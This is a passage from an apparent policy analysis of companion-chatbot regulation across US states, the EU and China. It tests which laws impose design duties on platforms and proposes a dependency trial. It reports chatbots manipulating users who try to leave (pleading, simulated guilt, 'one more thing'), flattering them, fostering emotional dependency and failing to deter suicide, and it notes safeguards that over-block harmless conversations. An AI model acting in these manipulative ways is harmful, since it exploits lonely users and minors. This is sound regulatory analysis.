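AI literacy seems most promising when a companion chatbot uses something like ordinary persuasion. A new user who has read that some apps try to keep people talking after they say goodbye might recognize "one more thing" as a tactic and close the app. The same lesson would not help with unsolicited content, because the user already knows the message is unwanted.

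## What a mandatory design duty is and which laws contain one

A design duty binds the platform whatever the user does, unlike a lesson or a warning, which works only if the user acts on it. Any clause in a statute can therefore be tested by asking whether its safeguard would still work if the user, and any parent, did nothing.

Disclosure rules fail the test. Parental controls also fail unless the law sets the default settings for children whose parents don't use the controls. Crisis protocols usually pass in part, because a platform can stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide but can't make anyone call a hotline.

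Age checks are harder to classify, because they determine who gets the safer version of a chatbot rather than making the chatbot itself safer. A child is protected without doing anything if the platform restricts all users until they prove they are adults, but can remove the protection by lying if the platform accepts any birth year a user enters.

A general duty of care, such as Britain's Consumer Duty for financial firms, requires a company to prevent foreseeable harm without listing the steps it must take. Such a duty may lead to better design, but the company can argue that a good warning was enough. Liability for past harm may also persuade a platform to redesign its product, but it doesn't require any particular feature and usually depends on somebody suing.

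A law can pass the test even if the work it requires isn't worth doing, because the test only covers who does that work. For example, a law that banned companion chatbots from using exclamation marks would pass.

The table applies the test to five American laws and one European proposal.

| Measure | In effect | Works if nobody acts | Needs the user or a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | November 2025 | Detecting suicidal messages | AI reminders, following up a crisis referral |
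| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Preventing suicide content; blocking some sexual content for known minors | AI notices, break reminders, a warning about minors |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | No claims to be human; no sexual content or manipulative engagement for minors | AI reminders, following up a crisis referral |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | Twelve barred features, unless the platform has checked that the user is an adult | Very little |
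| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Strict defaults and barred behaviours for minors | Usage reminders, any change to the defaults |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal only | No features likely to create emotional dependency in minors; limits on memory | Opting out of chatbots inside other services |

### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law relies mostly on notices, which work only if the user responds to them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a platform to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The platform must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break every three hours.

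Two other clauses pass at least partly. A platform can't offer a companion to anyone, including adults, unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For known minors, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That wording doesn't seem to cover a written erotic scene that doesn't tell the minor to do anything, which is a serious omission for a mainly text-based product.

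SB 243 has no clause on dependency, although an earlier version nearly had one. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that version required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards, which slot machines also use, and to undergo regular independent audits. It would have protected users of any age. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and the legislature dropped both provisions before passing it.

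In 2026 California passed a much stronger law, named after Adam Raine. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The statute, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires platforms to start a child's account with long-term memory and push notifications off and with use limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these defaults. This parental control passes the test because the strictest settings stay in place if no parent links an account.

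Platforms must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The last of these is close to a direct ban on inviting dependency. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the platform must assess the risks to children and take steps to reduce them.

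SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in protections for known minors before these duties begin on 1 July 2027, in what looks like a drafting error. It deletes SB 243's protections and sets no later date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the old protections would end six months before most of the new ones start.

### New York, where everyone is a minor until shown otherwise

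New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Its 2025 law requires recurring reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and a referral to a crisis service when someone expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the governor's announcement (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*). It covers adults, but leaves them to act on the reminders and the referral.

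The state's second law is very different. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The version the legislature passed, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars twelve "unsafe" features for minors. The chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, make emotional appeals, or ask about the user's feelings unprompted. It also may not use personal information that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

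A platform may offer these features only to users whom an approved age check has shown to be adults. It can't rely on a user's claim to be 18, though it may accept a user's claim to be a minor. The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants, but exempts narrow tools such as customer service bots.

S9051B also voids any contract term that shifts liability under the law onto someone in return for access to the service. A platform apparently couldn't escape that liability with a use-at-your-own-risk clause like the one OpenAI cited in the Raine case, so New York has closed one way for companies to shift responsibility back to users.

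The breadth of the bans has drawbacks. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use its knowledge of the allergy to warn the child. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems exaggerated for a homework assistant that doesn't pretend to be a friend, but the ban on flattery could by itself cause trouble for a tutor that praises good work.

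New York and California also differ in what counts as a breach. S9051B covers a feature that produces barred output "at any point" in an interaction, and it is unclear whether a single reply is enough. Suppose a chatbot sends minors in New York a million replies a day and one in 100,000 contains barred output. If a court counted each of those ten replies as a violation, penalties could reach $250,000 a day, at the maximum of $25,000 each. The same platform might be complying in California, because SB 1119 mostly requires reasonable measures, and even good measures will occasionally fail to control a language model's output.

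### Washington and the other states

Washington's law is the most precise about how a companion chatbot may keep someone talking. The House version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires reasonable measures against manipulative engagement with minors. Examples of such engagement include simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes similar requirements in the enacted law.

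These bans match several of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues recorded, but the most effective one, "one more thing", involves no distress or guilt. It might count as a statement meant to discourage breaks, which Washington also bars, but a platform could argue that the message was only informative. A regulator who wants to cover such cases would do better to measure how often people stay after trying to leave than to keep adding phrases to a list.

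The bans apply only if the platform knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may lose the protection without changing any settings. Whom a clause covers can therefore depend on the user, even when the clause imposes a genuine design duty.

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with SB 243 won't be enough in either state, partly because both have stricter rules on manipulative engagement.

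Tobey and colleagues count twelve states with companion chatbot laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. SB 1119 and S9051B came after this count and strengthen the rules in two of those twelve states.

A few states go beyond the usual notices, crisis protocols and protections for minors. Colorado and Georgia require platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Connecticut forbids a platform from offering minors a companion chatbot if the platform can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is stricter than requiring reasonable measures, because a platform could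 take many sensible precautions and still know that its chatbot sometimes fails.

Oregon requires a platform's crisis protocol to provide additional intervention for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and the platform must use clinical expertise to decide what that intervention should be. A rule like this would have required OpenAI to do more for Adam Raine long before the hundredth referral.

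### The European proposal and other national rules

European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though parts of its AI, platform and data protection laws might apply. One of these is the Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of safety, with an exception for small firms (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). This duty is general, and the European Commission needed more than 60 pages of guidelines to explain what it might involve.

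On 17 September 2026, the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, best known for a provision that would limit the ability of children under 15 to open social media accounts on their own. The proposal would impose design rules on companion chatbots rather than an equivalent minimum age. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

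In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) describes the rules in Article 14. Providers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the chatbot couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though the smallest firms would be exempt from monitoring. A chatbot inside a game or social network couldn't turn on automatically.

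Nearly all of this passes the test. It also goes beyond most American laws by covering the combined effect of a design, even when no single sentence is forbidden. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message might be harmless alone, but months of them could leave the child dependent.

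The weakness is that nobody has defined when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh adds that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover model training, which produces much of a chatbot's warmth and agreeableness. That may matter less than it seems, since a platform that has to avoid an effect usually can't excuse itself by saying that training produced it. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

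China has been more willing to regulate adults' dependency. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would bar providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users are, intervene in cases of addiction, and let people leave an emotional companion without obstruction. The draft also required a pop-up after two hours, which is an ordinary user-side measure. Assessing everyone's dependency would require extensive surveillance, so other countries may not want to copy that part.

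Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* lists Australia among the countries developing rules. Australia's industry codes, which began covering companion chatbots in March 2026, mainly use age checks to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. They address unsolicited content much more than dependency.

The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. Its sponsor's summary, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026), mentions unhealthy emotional dependence and calls for risk assessments before launch, before major updates and every year.

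Federal law could also override the states' rules. A December 2025 presidential order called for a national framework that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety. If Congress took that approach, any design duties that states had adopted for adults would be the most likely to be overridden.

### What remains for parents and adults

Almost all of these measures give parents a large role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version of SB 1119 as "empowering parents with proper tools to protect their own children", which could be a textbook example of responsibilization. The final law is better than that phrase suggests, because its defaults protect children whose parents never use the tools. But it also requires platforms to promote the controls, and parents can lift the two-hour limit under pressure from their child. Members of the European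 Parliament proposed leaving even more to parents, with a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

Parents can't supervise AI use they don't know about. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. A law that relies on parents to notice AI use will therefore miss many children, including some who use a chatbot for emotional support.

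Companies favour a mixture of duties and parental tools. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* recommends mandatory under-18 safety policies and safeguards against manipulative output, along with common standards for parental controls, so it does not leave everything to families. But Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* argues that parental controls do not address the growing reliance on AI, and quotes a critic who wants disincentives to dependency for users of all ages.

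These laws protect adults very little. The American laws require notices and protection against suicidal content. Washington's companion law also bars chatbots from claiming to be human, but it doesn't bar them from pleading with an adult who tries to leave. The EU's Digital Fairness Act may eventually do more for adults, because it deals with unfair commercial practices in general. Eurochild, a children's rights network, was already discussing the proposal in November 2026, though it focused mostly on the effects on children.

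Age-check rules protect some adults by accident. New York requires a platform to withhold the barred features from anyone whose age it hasn't checked. In California, a platform that doesn't determine users' ages must give all of them the children's protections. A lonely adult could therefore refuse to prove his age and keep a companion that doesn't flatter him or remember his troubles, if the platform still lets him in. He loses this protection once he proves his age, even if he is badly dependent on the companion.

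A law could easily turn this accident into a proper option by requiring platforms to offer adults the restricted version on request and to wait a few days before switching it off. The user would still have to make a choice, but only once and at a calm moment, and the platform would then apply the restrictions.

### How to measure a harm that takes months

A regulator can check many of these rules quickly. A tester can open a child's account to see whether notifications are off, or say goodbye to the chatbot a thousand times and count the manipulative replies. A ban on designs likely to create dependency is harder to enforce, because the regulator needs to know how the design affects people over several months.

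One approach is to run quick tests on every update and a long trial before any major change. The trial protocol below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a platform wants to give its companion a warmer personality. Independent researchers recruit 6,000 adults who have just signed up and agree to take part. A computer randomly gives half the warmer companion and half a reference version. The reference version uses the same model but has a neutral tone and never messages users to get them to return.

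Six months later, the researchers question everyone, including people who have quit. They count people as dependent only if they have both tried and failed to cut down and been seriously distressed by a change to the companion or a period without it.

The regulator has decided that the new version may make at most 2 percentage points more people dependent than the reference version. Because any trial has some random error, the platform must show that even a pessimistic estimate stays below this limit. With *n* people in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the shares who become dependent with the new and reference versions, the new version passes if

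(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / *n*] < 0.02.

The second term is the usual margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. Suppose 6% of people using the warmer companion become dependent, compared with 5% of those using the reference version. With 3,000 people in each group, the margin is about 1.15 points, so the pessimistic estimate is 2.15 points and the warmer companion fails. With 5,000 in each group and the same rates, the estimate would be 1.89 points and the warmer companion would pass.

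Under this rule, uncertainty about harm counts against the platform. If the regulator had to prove harm instead, the platform would benefit from running a trial too small to detect it.

The 2-point limit is a political choice. It would permit up to 20,000 more dependent people for every million users, which may be too many for a product with small benefits but acceptable for one that helps a lot of people. The regulator should keep the same reference version for several years. If each release only had to stay within 2 points of the previous one, five releases could add almost 10 points without any of them failing.

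Platforms can't run a six-month trial before every weekly update. They could instead keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on the reference version and compare them with everyone else every few months. This would reveal slow changes that the quick tests missed, without requiring anyone to read private conversations.

Testing on minors needs more care, since researchers shouldn't assign children to a design they suspect is harmful. They could instead study the introduction of a safeguard. If a platform turned off push notifications for a random half of its teenage users in March and for the rest in June, researchers could compare the two groups in May. They would have to report results for younger and older children separately because, as Roeingh notes, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

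The protocol has weaknesses. It relies on self-reports, and six months may be too short. Small companies might be unable to recruit 10,000 people, so several would have to share a trial or a regulator would have to pay for it. The protocol also measures only harm, but a regulator would want to know whether the reference version left more people lonely.

None of the American laws in the table requires anything like this. SB 1119 comes closest. It requires platforms to summarize their evaluations of severe emotional harm to children, and auditors to describe how the platform tested its safeguards. But it doesn't define dependency or set a minimum length for a trial, so a platform could probably comply by running simulated conversations for an afternoon.

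### Enforcement so far

There has been little time to enforce the companion laws, since nine of the twelve states' laws don't take effect until 2027. The main public actions have relied on older law. The eight state lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026 mostly allege deception, and Italy's data protection authority used privacy law when it fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

The new laws differ in who can enforce them. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Hunton reports that individuals can sue in Washington too. New York's S9051B relies on the attorney general, who must run a website for complaints. SB 1119 lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.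 A child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot might not meet that standard until quite late.

California's attorney general must also set up a public complaint system for companion chatbots by 2028. Unlike most of the law, this could help adults, because any consumer can use it. If the attorney general published the complaint figures, they would also show whether dependent users complain less than people who receive unwanted content.

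SB 1119 requires independent audits to start by 2029, but it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The audits will therefore reach the large general providers first. Character.AI's income in August 2026 was equivalent to about $64 million a year, so an app of its size can go without an audit until 2032.

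## Whether the theory supports mandatory design duties

The argument from responsibilization to mandatory design duties has five premises:

1. Users cannot adequately reduce emotional dependency and unsolicited content by themselves.
2. Platforms can reduce these harms, and at a lower cost.
3. Leaving the work to users will not correct itself.
4. When the people exposed to a harm cannot control it, somebody else can, and no correction is coming, the law should bind whoever has the control.
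5. A workable duty exists that would not do more harm than good.

If all five are true, the law should impose such a duty on platforms. Responsibilization theory raises the question of who can prevent the harm, and it gives some reasons to expect that users will keep doing the work of mitigating it. But it doesn't establish what the law ought to do or which rule would succeed.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

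The evidence supports the claim that users can't adequately protect themselves, at least for minors and for adults who are already attached to a chatbot. The claim is weaker for adults who have just signed up.

One objection to mandatory design duties is that parents can protect their own children. Ambrose (2026) argues this in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Parents know how mature their child is, and a feature that harms one child may help another. But Ambrose also opposes legal time limits, partly because children can get round them by opening a second account or borrowing a friend's, and children can get round a parent's time limit in the same ways.

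In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the least expense. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Calabresi and a colleague later asked instead who is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. Platforms fit that description well, because they can compare versions of a chatbot across many users.

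Suppose a companion app with a million users sends pleading messages to people who say goodbye. If each user could turn these off in the settings in ten minutes, and their time is worth $12 an hour, the total cost to users is $2 million. The platform might remove the feature for $100,000 in engineering and $500,000 in lost income. The platform is then the cheapest cost avoider even if every user finds the setting, which is unlikely.

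Making all companions colder is different, because much of the loss would fall on users. If a million people would each pay $5 a month to keep the warmth, removing it would be a loss to them of $60 million a year. At the rate in Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 43,000 fewer of them would show signs of dependency with a cold version. The change would be worthwhile only if dependency did each of those 43,000 people at least $1,400 or so of harm a year. That is possible, but nobody has measured it. What people would pay is also a poor guide to what the warmth is worth to them, since a dependent user might pay a great deal.

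The platform is therefore clearly the cheapest cost avoider for harm from a chatbot's pleading, and probably for harm from sexual messages to someone who has asked not to receive them. Whether the same is true for harm from a chatbot's warmth depends on how much good the warmth does.

### What self-sustainment adds

These claims about users and platforms may justify a duty even without responsibilization theory. Regulators require sound brakes because carmakers can test them and most drivers can't, and that reason doesn't depend on whether drivers blame themselves for crashes.

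Whether responsibilization sustains itself mainly affects whether a design duty must be mandatory and how soon it should come. Suppose platforms have a fixed chance, *p*, of voluntarily solving a problem each year. The average wait is then 1/*p* years. If *p* is 50%, the average wait is two years, and a law might take that long to pass and come into force. If *p* is 5%, the average wait is twenty years.

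Shamir's work on voluntary corporate responsibility gives a reason to expect a low *p*. A company can cite its voluntary good conduct as a reason not to regulate, then abandon that conduct later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the child-safety features at Google and OpenAI, which are largely voluntary. The advocacy group adds that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, in order to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

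Companies sometimes act before a law requires them to. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have restricted minors' access to their chatbots. But they did so amid lawsuits and proposed legislation, so this is weak evidence of what they would do without that pressure, or of what they would do for adults.

A company may even ask for a law. OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This doesn't fit easily with Shamir's account of companies resisting binding rules, though a company that helps write a law can still shape its terms. It may also want the law to bind less careful competitors.

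The claim that the shift won't correct itself has to mean that it won't do so without legislation. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. Even if these laws are correcting the shift, they don't show that legislation is unnecessary.

### A dilemma for the strong version

According to a strong version of the theory, leaving users to mitigate harm always creates enough self-blame, resignation and faith in partial remedies to protect the arrangement. This version is a poor basis for recommending design duties, because it implies that legislatures will reject them or turn them back into tasks for users, which would make the recommendation pointless. The strong version would be false if legislatures passed duties that really moved the work to platforms.

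The strong version is false, at least for minors. In 2025, California seemed to support it when the governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred platforms from offering minors any companion that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges, and signed SB 243, which relies mostly on notices. But a year later the state passed SB 1119, which sets strict defaults. In New York, the Assembly unanimously passed the ban on "unsafe" features despite significant opposition from technology and business groups, Bloomberg Government reported.

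There is better evidence that legislatures turn companies' design duties back into tasks for users or their parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a federal bill that would let children under 13 use chatbots only through a family account. The account would start on the most protective settings, which is a design duty, but parents would then vet and manage the safeguards. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) finds that most proposed laws address missing guardrails but not addictive design or possible damage to children's social skills.

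Courts may also help keep harm mitigation with users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that when courts blocked earlier child-safety laws on free-speech grounds, they treated parental controls as a less restrictive alternative. If so, user-side measures can help keep responsibility with users even if no user blames himself, because each new parental tool makes a design duty harder to defend in court. In a June ruling that fits this pattern, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules for social media but allowed a dashboard on which parents can monitor their children's accounts, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

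But user-side measures can fail in court too. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a judge stopped Colorado from making platforms tell minors about health effects. According to Mion's *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law* (2026), NetChoice, the trade group that brought the Colorado case, has now sued New York over its warning label law.

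A weaker version of the theory avoids the dilemma by predicting only that the work of mitigating slow and private harms tends to stay with users. It suggests passing duties while public attention is high, and writing them so that platforms can't hand that work back to users.

The weaker version most strongly predicts persistence for dependent adults, but a duty to protect adults from their own attachments is the hardest kind to justify. A duty to protect minors is much easier to justify, and legislatures are already imposing such duties without relying on the theory.

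### From a description to a recommendation

An arrangement can sustain itself and still be a good one, as when parents teach their children to cross the road.

The step from description to recommendation therefore depends on the moral premise that duties should bind whoever has control. In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) say it is "neither fair nor effective" to expect individuals to resist systems built to encourage reliance. Calabresi's reasoning supports the claim about effectiveness, but the claim about fairness needs a separate premise, perhaps that a company which profits from attachment and controls how it develops should bear more of the risk. Eom and colleagues likewise want platforms to be responsible for what they control.

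Control alone is too broad a test for imposing legal duties. A novelist controls whether a book has an ending that leaves readers in tears, and a former lover controls whether to answer the phone, but the law should regulate neither choice. The premise is more plausible if it covers only serious harms that people haven't knowingly accepted, and only duties that leave most of what they value intact. Responsibilization theory can't settle whether a particular duty meets those conditions.

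Followers of Foucault might have reservations about mandatory design duties, because a regulator who defines healthy attachment is also shaping how people govern themselves. This is a reason to prefer duties that leave the definition to users where possible.

### Adults' autonomy and safeguards that shame

Whether a design duty would do more harm than good depends on the duty, because a ban on pleading and a ban on warmth raise very different objections.

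Many adults value their companion chatbots and don't want protection from them. One person whom Eom and colleagues interviewed disliked the assumption that "I need to be somehow rescued". Another supported age restrictions but thought adults could tell when a conversation was becoming inappropriate and decide whether to continue. Chatbots are also available at any hour, which matters where other help is scarce. Ambrose reports that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans.

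Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering chatbots even when the chatbots gave bad advice, and treats this preference as a reason not to restrict flattery. But the finding also suggests that people are poor judges of when flattery is misleading them. Still, the law usually lets adults choose things that are bad for them.

This objection doesn't rule out a duty that makes the platform do what the user has already asked. If an adult says goodbye, the companion shouldn't plead with her to stay. If she has chosen a platonic friend, the platform should check replies for sexual advances before she sees them. These rules restrict the company without deciding how she should live. The objection would rule out a compulsory daily limit for adults or a ban on romance.

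Safeguards can also humiliate the people they are supposed to protect, as the ChatGPT user with the blue badge found. Another participant preferred Gemini's fixed banners, which gave legal and medical caveats without changing the tone of the conversation. A New York bill, S 5668, would impose a harsher safeguard by shutting down certain companions for 24 hours after a possible expression of self-harm is detected. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to the bill. Besides the legal problem, the shutdown may teach users not to disclose thoughts of self-harm, since they would lose their companion for doing so.

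A duty to intervene in a crisis can still be justified if it requires the platform to offer human help while keeping the conversation open, explain what it has done, and let the user appeal. Eom and colleagues also recommend that users help design these safeguards. They should include people who have been through a crisis, since those people are most likely to know which responses feel like punishment.

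### American free-speech law

The First Amendment limits how American governments can regulate speech. Companies claim a right to speak through their chatbots, and users may have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats the users' claim as stronger because it doesn't depend on finding a human speaker. The ruling in *Garcia* left the question open, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticizes the judge's free-speech analysis as cursory.

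Recent social media cases suggest which design duties might survive in court. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suspend a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. Its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) finds that Meta, TikTok and Google had not shown that their feeds were likely to be expressive. Their software predicts what will keep a person engaged, whatever the content is. For example, a platform shows someone a series of cat videos because that person is likely to keep watching, not because its executives think cats are good. Content moderation is different, since a company that removes hate speech is expressing a judgment about it.

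By analogy, it would probably be easier for a state to restrict training a companion to prolong conversations than to restrict particular sentences. But the analogy is imperfect because a feed arranges other people's posts, whereas a companion produces its own words, and "I missed you" looks much more like a message than the order of some videos does. New York's bans on flattery and emotional appeals are open to this objection. Courts can block rules about functions too. The same California court had earlier blocked default limits on notifications at certain hours, although an appeals court partly reversed that decision.

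Broad duties to avoid harmful effects have a worse record in court. Arkansas prohibited social media designs that could "cause" addiction, eating disorders or suicide. A judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it restricted speech on the basis of content, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. He also found that it covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A U.S. version of the European proposal's ban on features likely to create dependency could fail for the same reasons.

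Courts disagree about state restrictions on minors' social media use. Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* describes a February 2026 ruling against Virginia's law. In June, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio in a dispute over that state's restrictions. Masnick and Gellis' technology blog attacked the Ohio decision as moral panic.

Duties that enforce a user's own choice have the best prospects. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them material they found sexually provocative. The householder, not the government, decided what was unwelcome. A duty to honour a "no sexual content" setting would work in much the same way and is consistent with users' right to receive information, which TechFreedom emphasizes.

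### Users who go elsewhere

Strict rules may drive users to services that don't comply. Dignum and colleagues propose daily caps, no memory and no simulated empathy, but concede that frustrated users might find workarounds or turn to unregulated providers. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from the research centre CSMaP at New York University, also warns that users may change their behaviour to avoid the rules. Neither estimates how many users would switch.

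A simple calculation shows how many would have to. Suppose 6% of users become dependent on ordinary apps, a duty cuts this to 3%, and the rate on unregulated apps is 10%. If a share *m* of users move, the duty reduces dependency overall as long as

3(1 − *m*) + 10*m* < 6,

which means that fewer than 43% of users can move. If the duty only cuts the rate to 5%, the limit falls to 20%. A weak duty that annoys people could therefore make things worse.

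This objection is fairly weak against duties to prevent pleading and unwanted sexual messages, because most users dislike both. It is stronger against a duty to make companions cold, which would give attached users a strong reason to leave. Applying the same rules to every commercial provider would also help. Americans for Responsible Innovation suspects that teenagers already gravitate towards apps with fewer safeguards, which would be a particular problem for voluntary standards.

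Some people will run a model on their own computer, where platform duties don't apply. That is acceptable for adults, because they then have the control that justified imposing those duties on the platform.

### Over-restriction and ITIF's alternative

A platform that fears lawsuits may block far more than the law requires. Ambrose objects that a general duty of care is so vague that companies would cut off useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Eom and colleagues' interviews show that over-blocking already happens. Companies could also exclude lonely or depressed people altogether, much as lenders turned away poorer borrowers after mortgage reform.

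Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that without such a duty, parents have to anticipate every new way a chatbot might manipulate their child. A list of banned features will always miss some of these ways.

A duty to test for specific harms and publish the results is a reasonable compromise, if the tests also count how often safeguards block harmless conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* suggests another duty, to make chatbots for minors start without human-like qualities. This default should be easier to check than a ban on "excessively" flattering chatbots, and children could still get help with homework.

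ITIF prefers parental controls, AI literacy and narrow safeguards, such as crisis referrals. It opposes age checks for everyone, legal time limits and bans on flattery. Ambrose also rejects the word "addiction", because research doesn't show that chatbots cause harm on the scale of cigarettes. That objection is fair, but a modest design duty can be justified by less harm than cigarettes cause.

Her best proposal is a "child flag". A parent would flag a device once as a child's, and every app serving age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is set. Parents would have little to do, and adults would not have to submit identity documents. But the flag would not protect a child whose parent never sets it.

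Ambrose opposes a duty of care but accepts some platform duties. She praises a Utah law that requires developers to test a mental-health chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. She also recognizes that some reward schemes exploit children's inability to see that a company is manipulating them. But instead of banning unpredictable rewards, as Colorado does, she would have platforms give parents controls over them. It seems better to turn such rewards off by default and let parents turn them on. Families could still make different choices, and children whose parents never change the settings would be safer.

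Parental monitoring creates its own risks. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that the records the CHATBOT Act would require could attract hackers and people involved in lawsuits. Ambrose adds that some children confide in a chatbot about things they can't safely tell their parents. A duty that works without anyone reading the conversations avoids both problems.

### When a companion changes or disappears

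Many adults who oppose limits on their companions would welcome other kinds of duties. Eom and colleagues propose requiring companies to give notice of major model changes, let users take their data elsewhere, let them appeal safety interventions, and respond properly to reports of harm. These duties avoid most of the objections because they leave adults free to have the relationship they want and reduce the damage when a company alters or ends it.

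A duty to give notice might require platforms to tell users 60 days before a planned change and give them a chance to say goodbye. Platforms must still be able to fix a dangerous model immediately, but they should explain afterwards what they changed. A right to keep the same model forever would go too far, because it would preserve unsafe designs and might prolong dependency.

Portability would let users take their chat history and the companion's description to another service, which would make switching easier even if the copy isn't quite the same companion. To limit the privacy risk, the platform should give users a copy of what it already holds and create no new archive.

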